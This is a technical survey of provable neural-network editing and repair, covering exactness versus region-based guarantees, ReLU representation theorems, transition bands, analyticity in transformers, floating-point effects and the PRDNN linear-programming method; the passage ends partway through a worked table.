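# Exact and region-based guarantees when editing neural networks

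## What an edit changes and what can be promised about it

Editing a neural network means changing it after training so that it behaves differently on chosen inputs, and ideally nowhere else. Much of the literature calls this repair. An engineer may edit a network because it misclassifies certain images, gives an aircraft a wrong advisory, or has a skill its owner wants removed. Some editing methods provide only test results, while others come with a mathematical proof about the edited network. Such a proof may cover a few inputs or every point in a region, and it may guarantee a range of acceptable outputs or an exact value for each input.

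### Why people edit instead of retraining

The example that recurs throughout this literature is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. During development it relied on a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network reads five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a program that proves or refutes statements about such networks. They used it to find an input on which one network broke the rule that it should answer "clear of conflict" or repeat "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". They planned to fix this by retraining the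 network.

Retraining repeats the whole learning process with the inputs the network got wrong added to the training data. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) object in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that this takes days or weeks even for SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, and that the original training data may be private, deleted or lost. Retraining can also introduce new faults. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of faulty inputs, takes less computation and doesn't need the original data, but it risks forgetting, in which the network loses accuracy on inputs it used to get right.

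The evidence for these complaints is uneven. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) compares several ways of correcting 100 misread handwritten digits. Retraining with the full data raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. The 100 corrected digits account for that entire gain in a test set of 10,000, so accuracy on the other digits held steady. Fine-tuning lowered test accuracy to 81.9%. Forgetting is therefore an argument against fine-tuning, while cost and missing data are better arguments against retraining.

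Sotoudeh and Thakur took a network that correctly classifies 96.5% of clean handwritten digits but only about 20% of such digits under artificial fog. Fog can have any density, and gradually blending a clean image into its foggy version produces a straight line of infinitely many images. Sotoudeh and Thakur wanted the network to classify every image on that line correctly, but training of any kind can only use a sample of them.

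### A network as a function made of straight pieces

A feed-forward network is a function N(x; θ) of an input x and a list θ of weights and biases learned in training. When the network runs, θ stays fixed and only x varies. Most proofs are for networks in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active on an input when its output is positive.

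Two units are enough for a picture. Draw one input x on the left and two hidden units in the middle, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1). An arrow of weight −1 runs from h1 to the output on the right, and an arrow of weight +1 runs there from h2:

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Below 0 both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only h1 is active, and the output falls as −x. Above 1 both are active, their slopes cancel, and the output stays at −1. The graph is a ramp between two flat stretches. (It is a cut-down version of a three-unit example in Sotoudeh and Thakur.)

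An input's activation pattern is the list of units that are active on it, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Within a linear region the network is affine, meaning its output is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input coordinate. When the input has several coordinates, the regions have flat sides. A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, including its boundary. Each additional unit doubles the number of possible patterns, and each aircraft network has 300 units.

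Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its graph is one straight line, but different units are active to the left and right of zero. A definition based on activation patterns splits the line into separate regions, while one based only on the function treats it as a single region. Below, "linear region" refers to a region defined by its activation pattern.

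### Edits and specifications

An edit changes a trained network's weights or structure to alter its behaviour on chosen inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) keep the network's shape and switch off units, delete connections or shift biases. Fu and Li instead attach a small extra network and add its output to the original's. Fine-tuning is also an edit, but it comes without a proof.

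A single weight can affect both a unit's slope and the border between regions. If the weight from x into h2 rises from 1 to 2, the unit becomes ReLU(2x − 1). Its slope doubles, and the border between the two regions moves from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling, and it is a large part of why editing is hard. Wurm (2026) gives a more general reason in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Someone who checks a finished network treats the weights as constants, but an editor has to find them, so unknown weights multiply unknown activations.

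A specification states what the edit should achieve as a pair (P, Q), where P is a region of inputs and Q is the set of outputs allowed there. P can be a single point, which *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats as a box whose lower and upper limits coincide. For a foggy seven, P is the line from the clean image to the foggy one, and Q contains every list of scores in which "7" scores at least as high as each other digit. The aircraft rule is harder to specify because it allows either of two advisories, which can't be expressed as a single set of linear inequalities. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required the edited network to choose, at each point, whichever of the two the original network preferred there. A network that meets this stricter requirement also obeys the original rule, but the requirement can exclude acceptable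 edits.

### Four strengths of promise

Suppose the output of the two-unit network should lie in Q = [−0.8, −0.4] whenever x lies in P = [0.5, 1.5]. The unedited network fails for every x above 0.8.

The weakest promise is correctness on tested inputs. If we double the weight from h2 to the output, the network outputs −0.5 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, which Q allows. But it outputs −1 at x = 1, and every input strictly between 0.8 and 1.2 breaks the specification. More tests would expose this failure, but Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite deterministic black-box test can rule out all such failures. The aircraft system had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to show that the networks had no faults.

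A stronger promise is exactness at finitely many points. The editor lists inputs x₁, …, xₖ with outputs y₁, …, yₖ, and the method guarantees that the edited network N' satisfies N'(xᵢ) = yᵢ for each i. Requiring the output −0.5 at inputs 0.5 and 1.5 gives two linear equations in the outgoing weights a and b, namely 0.5a = −0.5 and 1.5a + 0.5b = −0.5. The only solution is a = −1 and b = 2, which is the doubling edit again. The outputs at these two inputs were previously only tested and are now proved, but the gap around x = 1 is as wide as before.

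A bound at every point of a region closes it:

for all x in P, N'(x) lies in Q

Lowering the weight from x into h1 from 1 to 0.8 is enough. The output becomes −0.8x up to x = 1 and 0.2x − 1 after that. Each piece is linear and takes its extreme values at its ends, so checking three points covers every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The output is −0.4 at 0.5, −0.8 at 1 and −0.7 at 1.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds the same change as the smallest that works in the first layer of their example.

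The strongest promise is equality with a designed function g at every point of the region:

for all x in P, N'(x) = g(x)

Let g be 0.8 times the old response, so g(x) = −0.8x up to x = 1 and −0.8 beyond. Multiplying both outgoing weights by 0.8 makes N' equal to g everywhere.

Equality is the ε = 0 case of the promise that |N'(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all x in P. The single-weight edit satisfies this promise with ε = 0.1, because it matches g up to x = 1 and then differs from it by 0.2(x − 1). The bound includes equality only if it uses "≤". *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) defines two networks as ε-equivalent when they differ by strictly less than ε, which is impossible at ε = 0, while *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses "≤". If a ReLU network can compute g, then N' − g is also a ReLU network,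 and the promise becomes an ordinary specification with Q = [−ε, ε]. Whether ε can be zero depends on g, since a ReLU network is continuous and cannot match a function that jumps within P.

| Edit | Output at x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 | Stays in Q on all of P | Largest distance from g on P | Output at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, −1, −1 | no | 0.2 | −1 |
| Double the weight out of h2 | −0.5, −1, −0.5 | no | 0.3 | 8 |
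| Lower the weight into h1 to 0.8 | −0.4, −0.8, −0.7 | yes | 0.1 | 1 |
| Multiply both outgoing weights by 0.8 | −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 | yes | 0 | −0.8 |

The guarantees above assume that networks compute with exact real numbers. Computers round, so the result depends on the precision and the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double. For the small models of Uddin and colleagues, the rounding error is around 10⁻¹³, and a proof whose margin is larger than that also holds for the program that runs. A proof of exact equality has no margin, so it may not hold for that program.

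The single-weight edit also has no slack. Its output reaches both ends of Q, so its certified radius, the distance by which P can grow on all sides before the claim fails, is zero. An editor can give a bound some slack by aiming for a slightly narrower Q. For example, changing only the bias of h2 in the original network, from −1 to −0.75, keeps the output between −0.75 and −0.5 on all of P. This doesn't work for an equality requirement, which allows only one output for each input and so can't be narrowed.

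### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network meets the specification. Szász and colleagues allow it to return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the network meets the specification whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the network meets the specification. In practice, people also expect a complete verifier to return "false" whenever the network doesn't meet the specification, so that it never returns "unknown".

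Bounding each unit separately is a crude method that is sound but incomplete. For the single-weight edit over P, h1 lies between 0.4 and 1.2 and h2 between 0 and 0.5, so the output −h1 + h2 must lie between −1.2 and 0.1. This bound is correct, but it is too loose to prove that the output lies between −0.8 and −0.4, which is also true. The method does not account for both units receiving the same x, so it can only return "unknown" for the tighter bound.

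Soundness matters more than completeness, and the scoring of the annual verification contest reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for "unknown" and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

An editing method is sound if it returns only networks that meet the specification, and complete if it finds an edit whenever one exists. Completeness therefore depends on which edits are allowed. Sotoudeh and Thakur change one layer at a time, in a modified architecture, and their algorithm either returns the smallest change that meets the specification or proves that the layer has none. Given 752 photographs, of which the unedited SqueezeNet classified only 18.6% correctly, the algorithm found an edit in seven of the network's ten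 editable layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on one. Fu and Li list this method as incomplete and prove that their own always finds a patch. The two results are compatible because Fu and Li's method can add units to the network.

### Inside the region and outside it

A specification for P does not constrain the network's output on inputs outside P. In the table, the single-weight edit does what Q requires but changes the output at x = 10 from −1 to 1, and the error keeps growing with x. The scaling edit changes the weights by twice as much in total but never changes the output by more than 0.2. A small change in weights therefore does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, and Fu and Li raise this objection to methods that minimise the change in weights.

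An edit's locality is the degree to which behaviour outside the chosen inputs stays the same, and it needs a separate guarantee. Fu and Li prove that linear regions that do not touch the edited one keep exactly the same outputs, and that a neighbouring region that met the specification before the edit still meets it. Uddin and colleagues certify separately that one skill has been removed in its region and that another has been preserved in another region. Wurm points out that locality matters in certification, where a patch should not invalidate the rest of a safety case that engineers have already argued.

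Most studies measure locality instead of proving it. Sotoudeh and Thakur measure drawdown, the accuracy lost after an edit on inputs unlike those in the specification. Their edit to the faulty aircraft network took 21 seconds and provably enforces the rule at every point of ten flat, two-dimensional slices through the five-dimensional input region. Of 5,466 sampled inputs that the network had handled correctly, the edit broke none and fine-tuning broke 650. Of another 5,466 inputs that had broken the rule, 216 still broke it after fine-tuning and 290 after the proved edit, so even the proved edit leaves failures outside the slices, in the region the rule was written for.

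The proved edit compared less favourably with fine-tuning on the foggy digits. With 100 lines in the specification, editing the second layer raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 42.9 points and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 2.4. Fine-tuning on points sampled from the same lines raised foggy accuracy by 60.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2, but at five times the learning rate the gain was 37.7 and the loss 31.4. Well-tuned fine-tuning therefore did better on average on unseen foggy digits, but only the proved edit guaranteed the right answer at every fog density along the 100 lines.

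## When a network can equal a designed function over a whole region

A network can be edited to equal a designed function g on a region P only if some network of the permitted kind equals g there. Whether such a network exists depends on the shape of g, the behavior required at the border of P, the activation functions and the size of the network.

### Which functions a ReLU network can equal

A ReLU network always computes a continuous function with finitely many affine pieces. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved the converse: for every continuous piecewise linear function there is a ReLU network that equals it at every point. Their proof starts from a theorem of Wang and Sun, which rewrites any such function of n inputs as a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of at most n + 1 affine functions. A network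 can compute each maximum in rounds, like a knockout tournament, with the identity

max(a, b) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b − a)

An editor can therefore write down the pieces of g before building the network. The two-unit network of the previous section has the pieces 0, −x and −1, and it equals max(−1, min(0, −x)). Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, describe how to get such a formula from a list of pieces and their regions. For each region, their method takes the minimum of all the pieces that lie on or above that region's own piece throughout the region. The function is the maximum of these minima. The method can fail when two pieces cross inside a region, but splitting the region along the crossing fixes this. The method is practical only for short lists, since the list for an existing network can be exponentially longer than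 the network.

Most functions an editor would want are piecewise linear and so pass this test. Examples include a constant, an affine function, the old output times a fixed factor, the old output plus an affine correction, and the old output clipped to an interval. The function x² fails because its slope changes at every point, while a ReLU network's slope is constant on each piece. The two therefore cannot be equal on any interval, however short.

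A piecewise affine network can approximate x² closely, though its smallest possible error depends on the width of its pieces. Suppose one affine piece covers an interval of width h with endpoints a and b and midpoint m, and let e(x) be x² minus that piece. The affine piece cancels in e(a) − 2e(m) + e(b), leaving a² − 2m² + b² = h²/2. If |e(x)| is at most E on the interval, this combination is at most 4E, so E is at least h²/8. The straight line through the curve's two endpoints, lowered by h²/8, achieves exactly this error.

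With n pieces on [0, 1], at least one piece has width 1/n or more. No placement of the breakpoints can therefore beat an error of

1/(8n²)

and n equal pieces attain it, because lowering every line by the same amount keeps them joined. For n = 10 the error is 0.00125, and for n = 100 it is 0.0000125. It never reaches zero.

### Where the region ends

Suppose the two-unit network should output −0.4 for every x in P = [0.5, 1.5] and keep its old output everywhere else. No continuous network can do this, because the old output at x = 1.5 is −1, so the new output would have to jump from −0.4 to −1 there. A continuous network can equal a target function g throughout P and keep its old output outside P only if g agrees with the old output along the whole border of P.

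If g and the old output differ at the region's border, the edit needs a transition band in which the change fades out. Let d be the gap at a border point, and let L be the steepest slope that the editor allows the change N' − N to have. The change has to fall from d to 0, so the band must be at least d/L wide. With L = 10, the gap of 0.6 at x = 1.5 requires a band of width 0.6/10 = 0.06, and the gap of 0.1 at x = 0.5 requires one of width 0.01. With these widths, the edited network returns to its old output at x = 0.49 on the left and x = 1.56 on the right. Inside the bands it matches neither function. For example, its output at x = 1.53 is −0.7.

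A steeper slope narrows the band but makes the network more sensitive to input errors. With L = 100, an error of 0.006 in measuring x can change the output by 0.6. The band's volume also grows relative to the region's as the number of inputs increases. With five inputs, as in the aircraft networks, a cube of side 1 has a volume of 1, and adding a band 0.06 wide on every side raises the total to 1.12⁵, or about 1.76. The band is then about three-quarters as large as the region the editor meant to change. Fu and Li's patches also have such a band. Each patch has full strength on the region and fades to zero over a distance that the user controls, because an immediate drop would make the network discontinuous.

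An affine correction on a bounded region always needs a band somewhere. Every point inside the region lies on a straight segment between two border points, and an affine function that is zero at both ends of a segment is zero all along it. A correction that vanishes on the whole border therefore has to bend inside the region. The simplest example is the tent that Uddin and colleagues build from three ReLUs:

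β[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]

A tent function is zero up to c − w, rises to βw at c, and returns to zero at c + w. It stays at zero after that because the slope changes of β, −2β and β sum to zero. A designed function that differs from the old output by a tent needs no transition band.

The same property lets a tent escape detection, because a narrow enough tent fits between any finite set of test inputs. Uddin and colleagues use this in their proof about the limits of black-box testing. In one of their examples, an edit that should have removed a skill passed tests on a grid of 40,401 inputs and on 300 random ones, but the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide. They also looked for such surviving regions in edited networks that ordinary training had produced, 80 for each number of inputs. They found none in networks with two or three inputs and three cases in networks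 with four or five.

### Why smooth networks are stricter

A tent can be exactly zero outside its base because an inactive ReLU unit contributes exactly zero. Most language models use smoother activation functions, such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. At z = −5, ReLU outputs 0 and GELU outputs about −0.0000014. Such remainders are tiny, but they rule out exact equality whatever the weights.

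The reason is real-analyticity. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and tanh have this property, but ReLU lacks it at zero. By the identity theorem, if two real-analytic functions on a connected domain agree on an open region, however small, they agree everywhere on that domain.

Suppose the original network N and the edited network N' are both real-analytic, and N' must equal N on some open region. Then they are equal everywhere, including on P, so N' equals g on P only if N already did. An exact edit on P also determines N' everywhere. For example, if N' equals 0.8 times N on a small region, it equals 0.8 times N at every input.

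Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the argument applies to transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Their theorem treats a transformer as a function of its weights and input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) taken together. Their proof shows that each part is analytic. Projections are polynomials, and the softmax in the attention mechanism is a ratio of exponentials whose denominator is always positive. LayerNorm, which rescales a vector by its spread, divides by a square root, and a small constant keeps the quantity under the root positive, where the root is analytic. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the whole model is too.

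Nikolaou and colleagues used this result to show that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states. They relied on a stronger form of the identity theorem, by which a real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. So any edit that changes the output anywhere in embedding space changes it almost everywhere.

They also checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models, including Llama-3, Gemma-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all 18 are analytic. But the survey covers only activation functions, and several of the models, such as Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3MoE, contain another part that is not even continuous. In these mixture-of-experts models, a router scores a set of sub-networks (the experts) for each token and runs only those with the highest scores. A small change in the input can abruptly change which experts run, so the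 identity theorem holds only among inputs for which the router makes the same choices. An editor can therefore change the weights of one expert and leave the output exactly the same for every input that never reaches that expert.

The argument also restricts edits less on text than on embeddings. Prompts have limited length and use tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), which builds on Nikolaou and colleagues' work, treats the set of prompts as finite for the same reason. In embedding space the prompts are isolated points, and an analytic function can be zero at isolated points without being zero everywhere, as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is at 1, 2 and 3. The identity theorem therefore does not rule out an edit that corrects the answer to one prompt and preserves the output exactly on all the others, though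 it does rule out exact preservation over a region of embedding space. Uddin and colleagues' proofs about transformers apply to such regions, but they still hold because they concern only whether an output is positive, and an analytic function can be positive throughout one region and negative throughout another.

In practice the remainder may not matter. At z = −10, GELU outputs about −8 × 10⁻²³, and adding that to a number near 1 in double precision leaves the number unchanged. An edit to a smooth network can therefore leave its outputs on a distant region the same in every stored digit, even though no proof in exact arithmetic could establish equality there.

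### When the size of the network is fixed

Arora and colleagues' representation theorem lets the network be as large as necessary. Many editing methods keep the network's shape and change only its weights, so they may be unable to produce the designed function g even when some network can represent it exactly.

In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit contributes at most one kink, at the input where it switches on or off, so H units give at most H + 1 pieces. Arora and colleagues state the equivalent bound that a function with p pieces needs at least p − 1 units. The edit that sets the output to −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5] produces a function with kinks at 0, 0.49, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.56. This function has six pieces, so it needs at least five units. The network has two, so no setting of its weights can produce it. Multiplying the old response by 0.8 worked in the previous section because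 it leaves every kink in place.

For x² on [0, 1], the same count gives a smallest possible error of 1/(8(H + 1)²). A network with one hidden layer of two units therefore has an error of at least 1/72, or about 0.014.

Adding layers quickly raises the maximum number of linear pieces a network can produce. Arora and colleagues construct functions that a network with 25 hidden layers and 125 units computes exactly, but that any network with at most five hidden layers needs at least 7,812 units to match. In the same family, ten layers of two units produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, but only about ten numbers determine where all of them fall, so an editor who needs a kink in one particular place can't count on getting it without moving others.

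With two or more inputs, the number of layers matters however wide each layer is. For example, the function max(0, x₁, x₂) has kinks along three rays that meet at a point. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's kink runs along a complete straight line, and no combination of these lines forms just those three rays. Such a network can approximate the function as closely as desired on a bounded region, but it can never equal it.

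If an edited one-hidden-layer network keeps a single hidden layer, the change N' − N is itself a function that one hidden layer can compute, so its kinks also run along complete lines. A change confined to a bounded region would have kinks that stop at the region's border. With two or more inputs, an edit that keeps a single hidden layer therefore cannot be confined to a bounded region, however many units the editor adds to that layer.

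The number of layers needed was a long-standing question, and much of the progress on it came in 2026. The knockout construction needs ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers for n inputs, and researchers had conjectured that this was the best possible. Bakaev and colleagues refuted the conjecture by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the knockout construction needs three. Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, then did the same for twelve numbers, so two hidden layers suffice for every continuous piecewise linear function of up to 11 inputs.

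Their method looks for a weighted sum of small two-layer blocks, drawn from a fixed set, that equals the maximum. The maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so it is enough to check inputs sorted from smallest to largest, where the maximum is the last one. On these inputs, the bends in the blocks must cancel, and what remains must equal the last input. These conditions form a finite system of linear equations, which a computer solves in exact rational arithmetic. In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) independently used a similar method for up to eight numbers, where they had to solve 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns.

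No known function needs more than two hidden layers, and Rueß and colleagues conjecture that none exists. The question is settled for the five inputs of the aircraft networks. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, their general bound is five hidden layers, compared with ten for the tournament. None of these results limits the width of the layers.

Whether a network can equal a function exactly also depends on what kind of numbers its weights can be. Rueß and colleagues show that a network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of ten, eleven or twelve numbers if its weights can include fractions such as 1/3, but not if every weight is a finite decimal. Computers usually store weights in binary floating point, where every number is a finite decimal (1/8 is 0.125), so they can't store the weights of such a network exactly.

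### Ways around the obstacles

An editor who meets one of these obstacles can enlarge the network, weaken the requirement or give up continuity.

| Way out | What it allows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add units or layers | Any continuous piecewise linear g, in a ReLU network | A larger network with a different shape |
| Accept a transition band | In a ReLU network, exactness on P and the old output beyond the band | Inputs in the band get neither output |
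| Use a discontinuous switch | Exactness right up to the border, even in a smooth network | Nearly identical inputs can get very different outputs |
| Require equality at finitely many inputs only | Targets that no network can match over a whole region, such as x² | No promise about the inputs in between |
| Accept a tolerance ε | Any continuous g on a bounded region | The output is only within ε of g |

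Several editing methods use switches. Sotoudeh and Thakur's modified architecture separates a unit's activation from its value. Fu and Li point out that this makes the edited network discontinuous. Some editors for language models replace an internal state whenever it comes within a set distance of a stored one.

The restriction to finitely many inputs matters less on a computer, which can represent only finitely many inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network outputs the target's value, rounded to the nearest floating-point number, at every input in that range that the computer can represent. The target can be x², or even a function with jumps. The result holds for ReLU, GELU, tanh and most other common activation functions.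 It holds even for a network with no activation function, because rounding errors make its layers slightly non-affine.

One weakness of the theorem as a guide to editing is that some target functions need a network at least as large as a table of all their outputs. A single input in single precision has about 2.1 billion possible values between −1 and 1, so a table with a four-byte output for each takes up about 8.5 GB. A network of a given shape whose weights take up fewer bits than the table has fewer possible settings than there are possible tables, so it cannot match all of them.

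Floating point can also spoil a construction that is exact on paper. One standard ReLU formula for the minimum of two numbers is

min(x, y) = ½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)]

The formula is always right in real arithmetic. But if x = 1 and y is a positive number so small that 1 + y and 1 − y both round to 1, the formula returns 0 instead of y. Hwang and colleagues had to design their network to avoid such errors.

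### What approximation theorems offer an editor

If approximate equality is enough, a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can come within any ε > 0 of any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Cybenko and Hornik proved this around 1990 in their universal approximation theorems, Cybenko for sigmoid activations and Hornik for any bounded activation function that is not constant.

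These theorems guarantee that a network close to g exists, but an editor who wants a guarantee over a region also needs a practical way to prove it. The method that needs the least computation is interval analysis, the unit-by-unit bounding described in the previous section. Its result depends on how the network computes a function as well as on the function itself. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two ReLU networks that both compute the ramp 1 − x between 0 and 1 and are flat on either side. For inputs from 0 to 1, the true outputs run from 0 to 1. Interval analysis finds exactly this range for one network and 0 to 1.5 for the other.

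Baader and colleagues prove that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network on which interval analysis gives the function's minimum and maximum over every box in the region to within δ. When each box is a single point, this is the classical universal approximation theorem for ReLU networks. The construction cuts the function horizontally into thin slices and rebuilds each slice from small bumps placed on a grid, clipping the sum so that it cannot exceed the height of the slice. Interval analysis can then lose precision in at most four slices for any box.

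The grid must be fine enough that the function changes by at most δ/2 between neighboring grid points. For a function of five inputs between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than any single input does, δ = 0.1 requires 21 grid points along each axis, or about four million points. Other constructions may need fewer, and Baader and colleagues leave open what size is necessary.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends their theorem from ReLU to most common activation functions. Hwang and colleagues' floating-point networks need no tolerance, because interval analysis on them returns the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded target function over every box.

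In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the result of Baader and colleagues, who fix the function and the tolerance first and then build a network to suit them. Mirman and colleagues instead fix the network first and then look for a specification that the analysis cannot prove. An editor is usually closer to the second situation, starting with a trained network and receiving the specification later.

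That is also why the approximation theorems give little help with finding an edit. Baader and colleagues build their network from the target function, without using the trained weights. Their theorem doesn't limit how many units an edit must add or how far the existing weights must move, and it doesn't provide a training method. An easy method seems unlikely, because *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* shows that constructing such a network is computationally hard in general.

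## Solving for new weights by linear programming

Editing a trained network requires deciding which weights to change and by how much. In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur formulated this as a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time. Their method, PRDNN, must first alter the network's architecture. Its 2023 successor, APRNN, keeps the architecture but places a stricter condition on the input region.

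### Why ordinary weights are hard to solve for

If the weight from x into h2 in the two-unit network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is treated as an unknown v, the output at the fixed input x = 0.5 is −0.5 + ReLU(0.5v − 1). This output stays at −0.5 until v reaches 2, and then it rises. The kink is at v = 2 because that is where the border of h2's active region, which lies at x = 1/v, crosses 0.5. As a function of its weights, the network therefore also has kinks, one for each time a border crosses an input in the specification.

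A solver that works on the weights directly has to consider each unit being either on or off for each input. With 100 units and ten inputs, there are 1,000 on-or-off choices and up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The problem is NP-hard even when only one layer may change, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Goldberger and colleagues tried this approach in 2020, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that on an aircraft network it could correct only three inputs, even after running for days.

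If no ReLU follows the last layer, the network's output is linear in that layer's weights, because it is a weighted sum of numbers that the edit doesn't change. PRDNN makes the output linear in the weights of any other layer too.

### Two copies of the network

A decoupled network contains two copies of the original. The first, the activation channel, runs as usual and determines which units are active. The second, the value channel, computes the output. Each of its units passes on its weighted sum, even a negative one, if the matching unit in the activation channel is active, and outputs zero otherwise. As long as the two copies have the same weights, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The editor then changes weights in the value channel only, so the borders between linear regions do not move.

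For a smooth activation function such as tanh, each value unit uses the tangent line at the input its activation unit receives. If that input is −1, tanh is about −0.76 and its slope is about 0.42, so the value unit turns a weighted sum z into −0.76 + 0.42(z + 1). Because the line touches the curve at −1, the unedited copy also reproduces the original output in this case.

Now fix an input x and vary the weights of one value layer. The layers before it deliver the same numbers as always. The edited layer multiplies those numbers by its weights and adds its biases, which is linear in the unknowns. Each later layer applies fixed weights and then passes or blocks each sum according to a fixed pattern, so it preserves linearity. The edited output is therefore

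N'(x) = N(x) + J_x Δ

where Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights and biases, and the matrix J_x (the Jacobian) holds the rate at which each output responds to each change. In an ordinary network this formula is an approximation for small Δ. In a decoupled network it is exact for any Δ, provided that only one value layer changes. If two layers changed, unknown weights would multiply each other and the constraints would become quadratic.

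A specification at x consists of linear inequalities on the output, such as the nine that make "7" score at least as high as every other digit. Substituting the formula turns each of them into a linear inequality on Δ. PRDNN uses a standard solver to find the smallest Δ that satisfies the inequalities for all the specified inputs, measuring size by either the sum of the absolute values of its entries or the largest of them. Absolute values are not linear, so to minimise their sum, the solver can instead minimise the sum of extra variables tᵢ under the constraints −tᵢ ≤ Δᵢ ≤ tᵢ.

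### An edit at two points

Sotoudeh and Thakur's first example asks for an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where the network gives −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it gives −1. Let Δ2 be the change in the weight into h1, Δ3 the change in the weight into h2, and Δ4 the change in the bias of h2. (The numbering is theirs. Δ1 belongs to a third unit, active only for negative x, which the two-unit version leaves out.) In the decoupled network,

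N'(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ2

N'(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ2 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4

The first target requires Δ2 to be at least 0.6. With Δ2 = 0.6, the second target requires 1.5Δ3 + Δ4 to be at least 1.7. Increasing Δ3 alone achieves this with the least change because Δ3 has the larger coefficient, so the smallest solution is Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 ≈ 1.13 and Δ4 = 0. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, each at the nearest edge of its allowed range.

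The edited output meets both targets but has an unwanted jump between them, at x = 1. It is −1.6x up to that point and about 0.53x − 1 beyond it, so it jumps there from −1.6 to about −0.47. The height of the jump is Δ3 + Δ4.

Copying the new weights into an ordinary network would remove the jump but also undo the edit. In that network, h2 would switch on at x ≈ 0.47, and the output at x = 0.5 would be about −0.73, which misses the first target.

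### From a region to its corners

PRDNN can enforce a specification at all of the infinitely many points in a region by constraining only finitely many. On each linear region the edited network is affine, and an affine function maps a polytope to the convex hull of its corners' images. If those images satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does every point in the hull. The edit doesn't move the borders of the linear regions, so the editor can list the regions once, intersect each with P, and impose the specification at every corner of the resulting polytopes. Unlike editing at separate points, this step requires piecewise-linear activation functions.

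For P = [0.5, 1.5] and Q = [−0.8, −0.4] the pieces are [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5]. The point x = 1 is a corner of both and needs two constraints, one for each piece, computed with the activation pattern that holds inside that piece. The four conditions are:

| Corner | Condition |
|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | −0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ2 ≤ −0.4 |
| x = 1, from the left | −0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ2 ≤ −0.4 |
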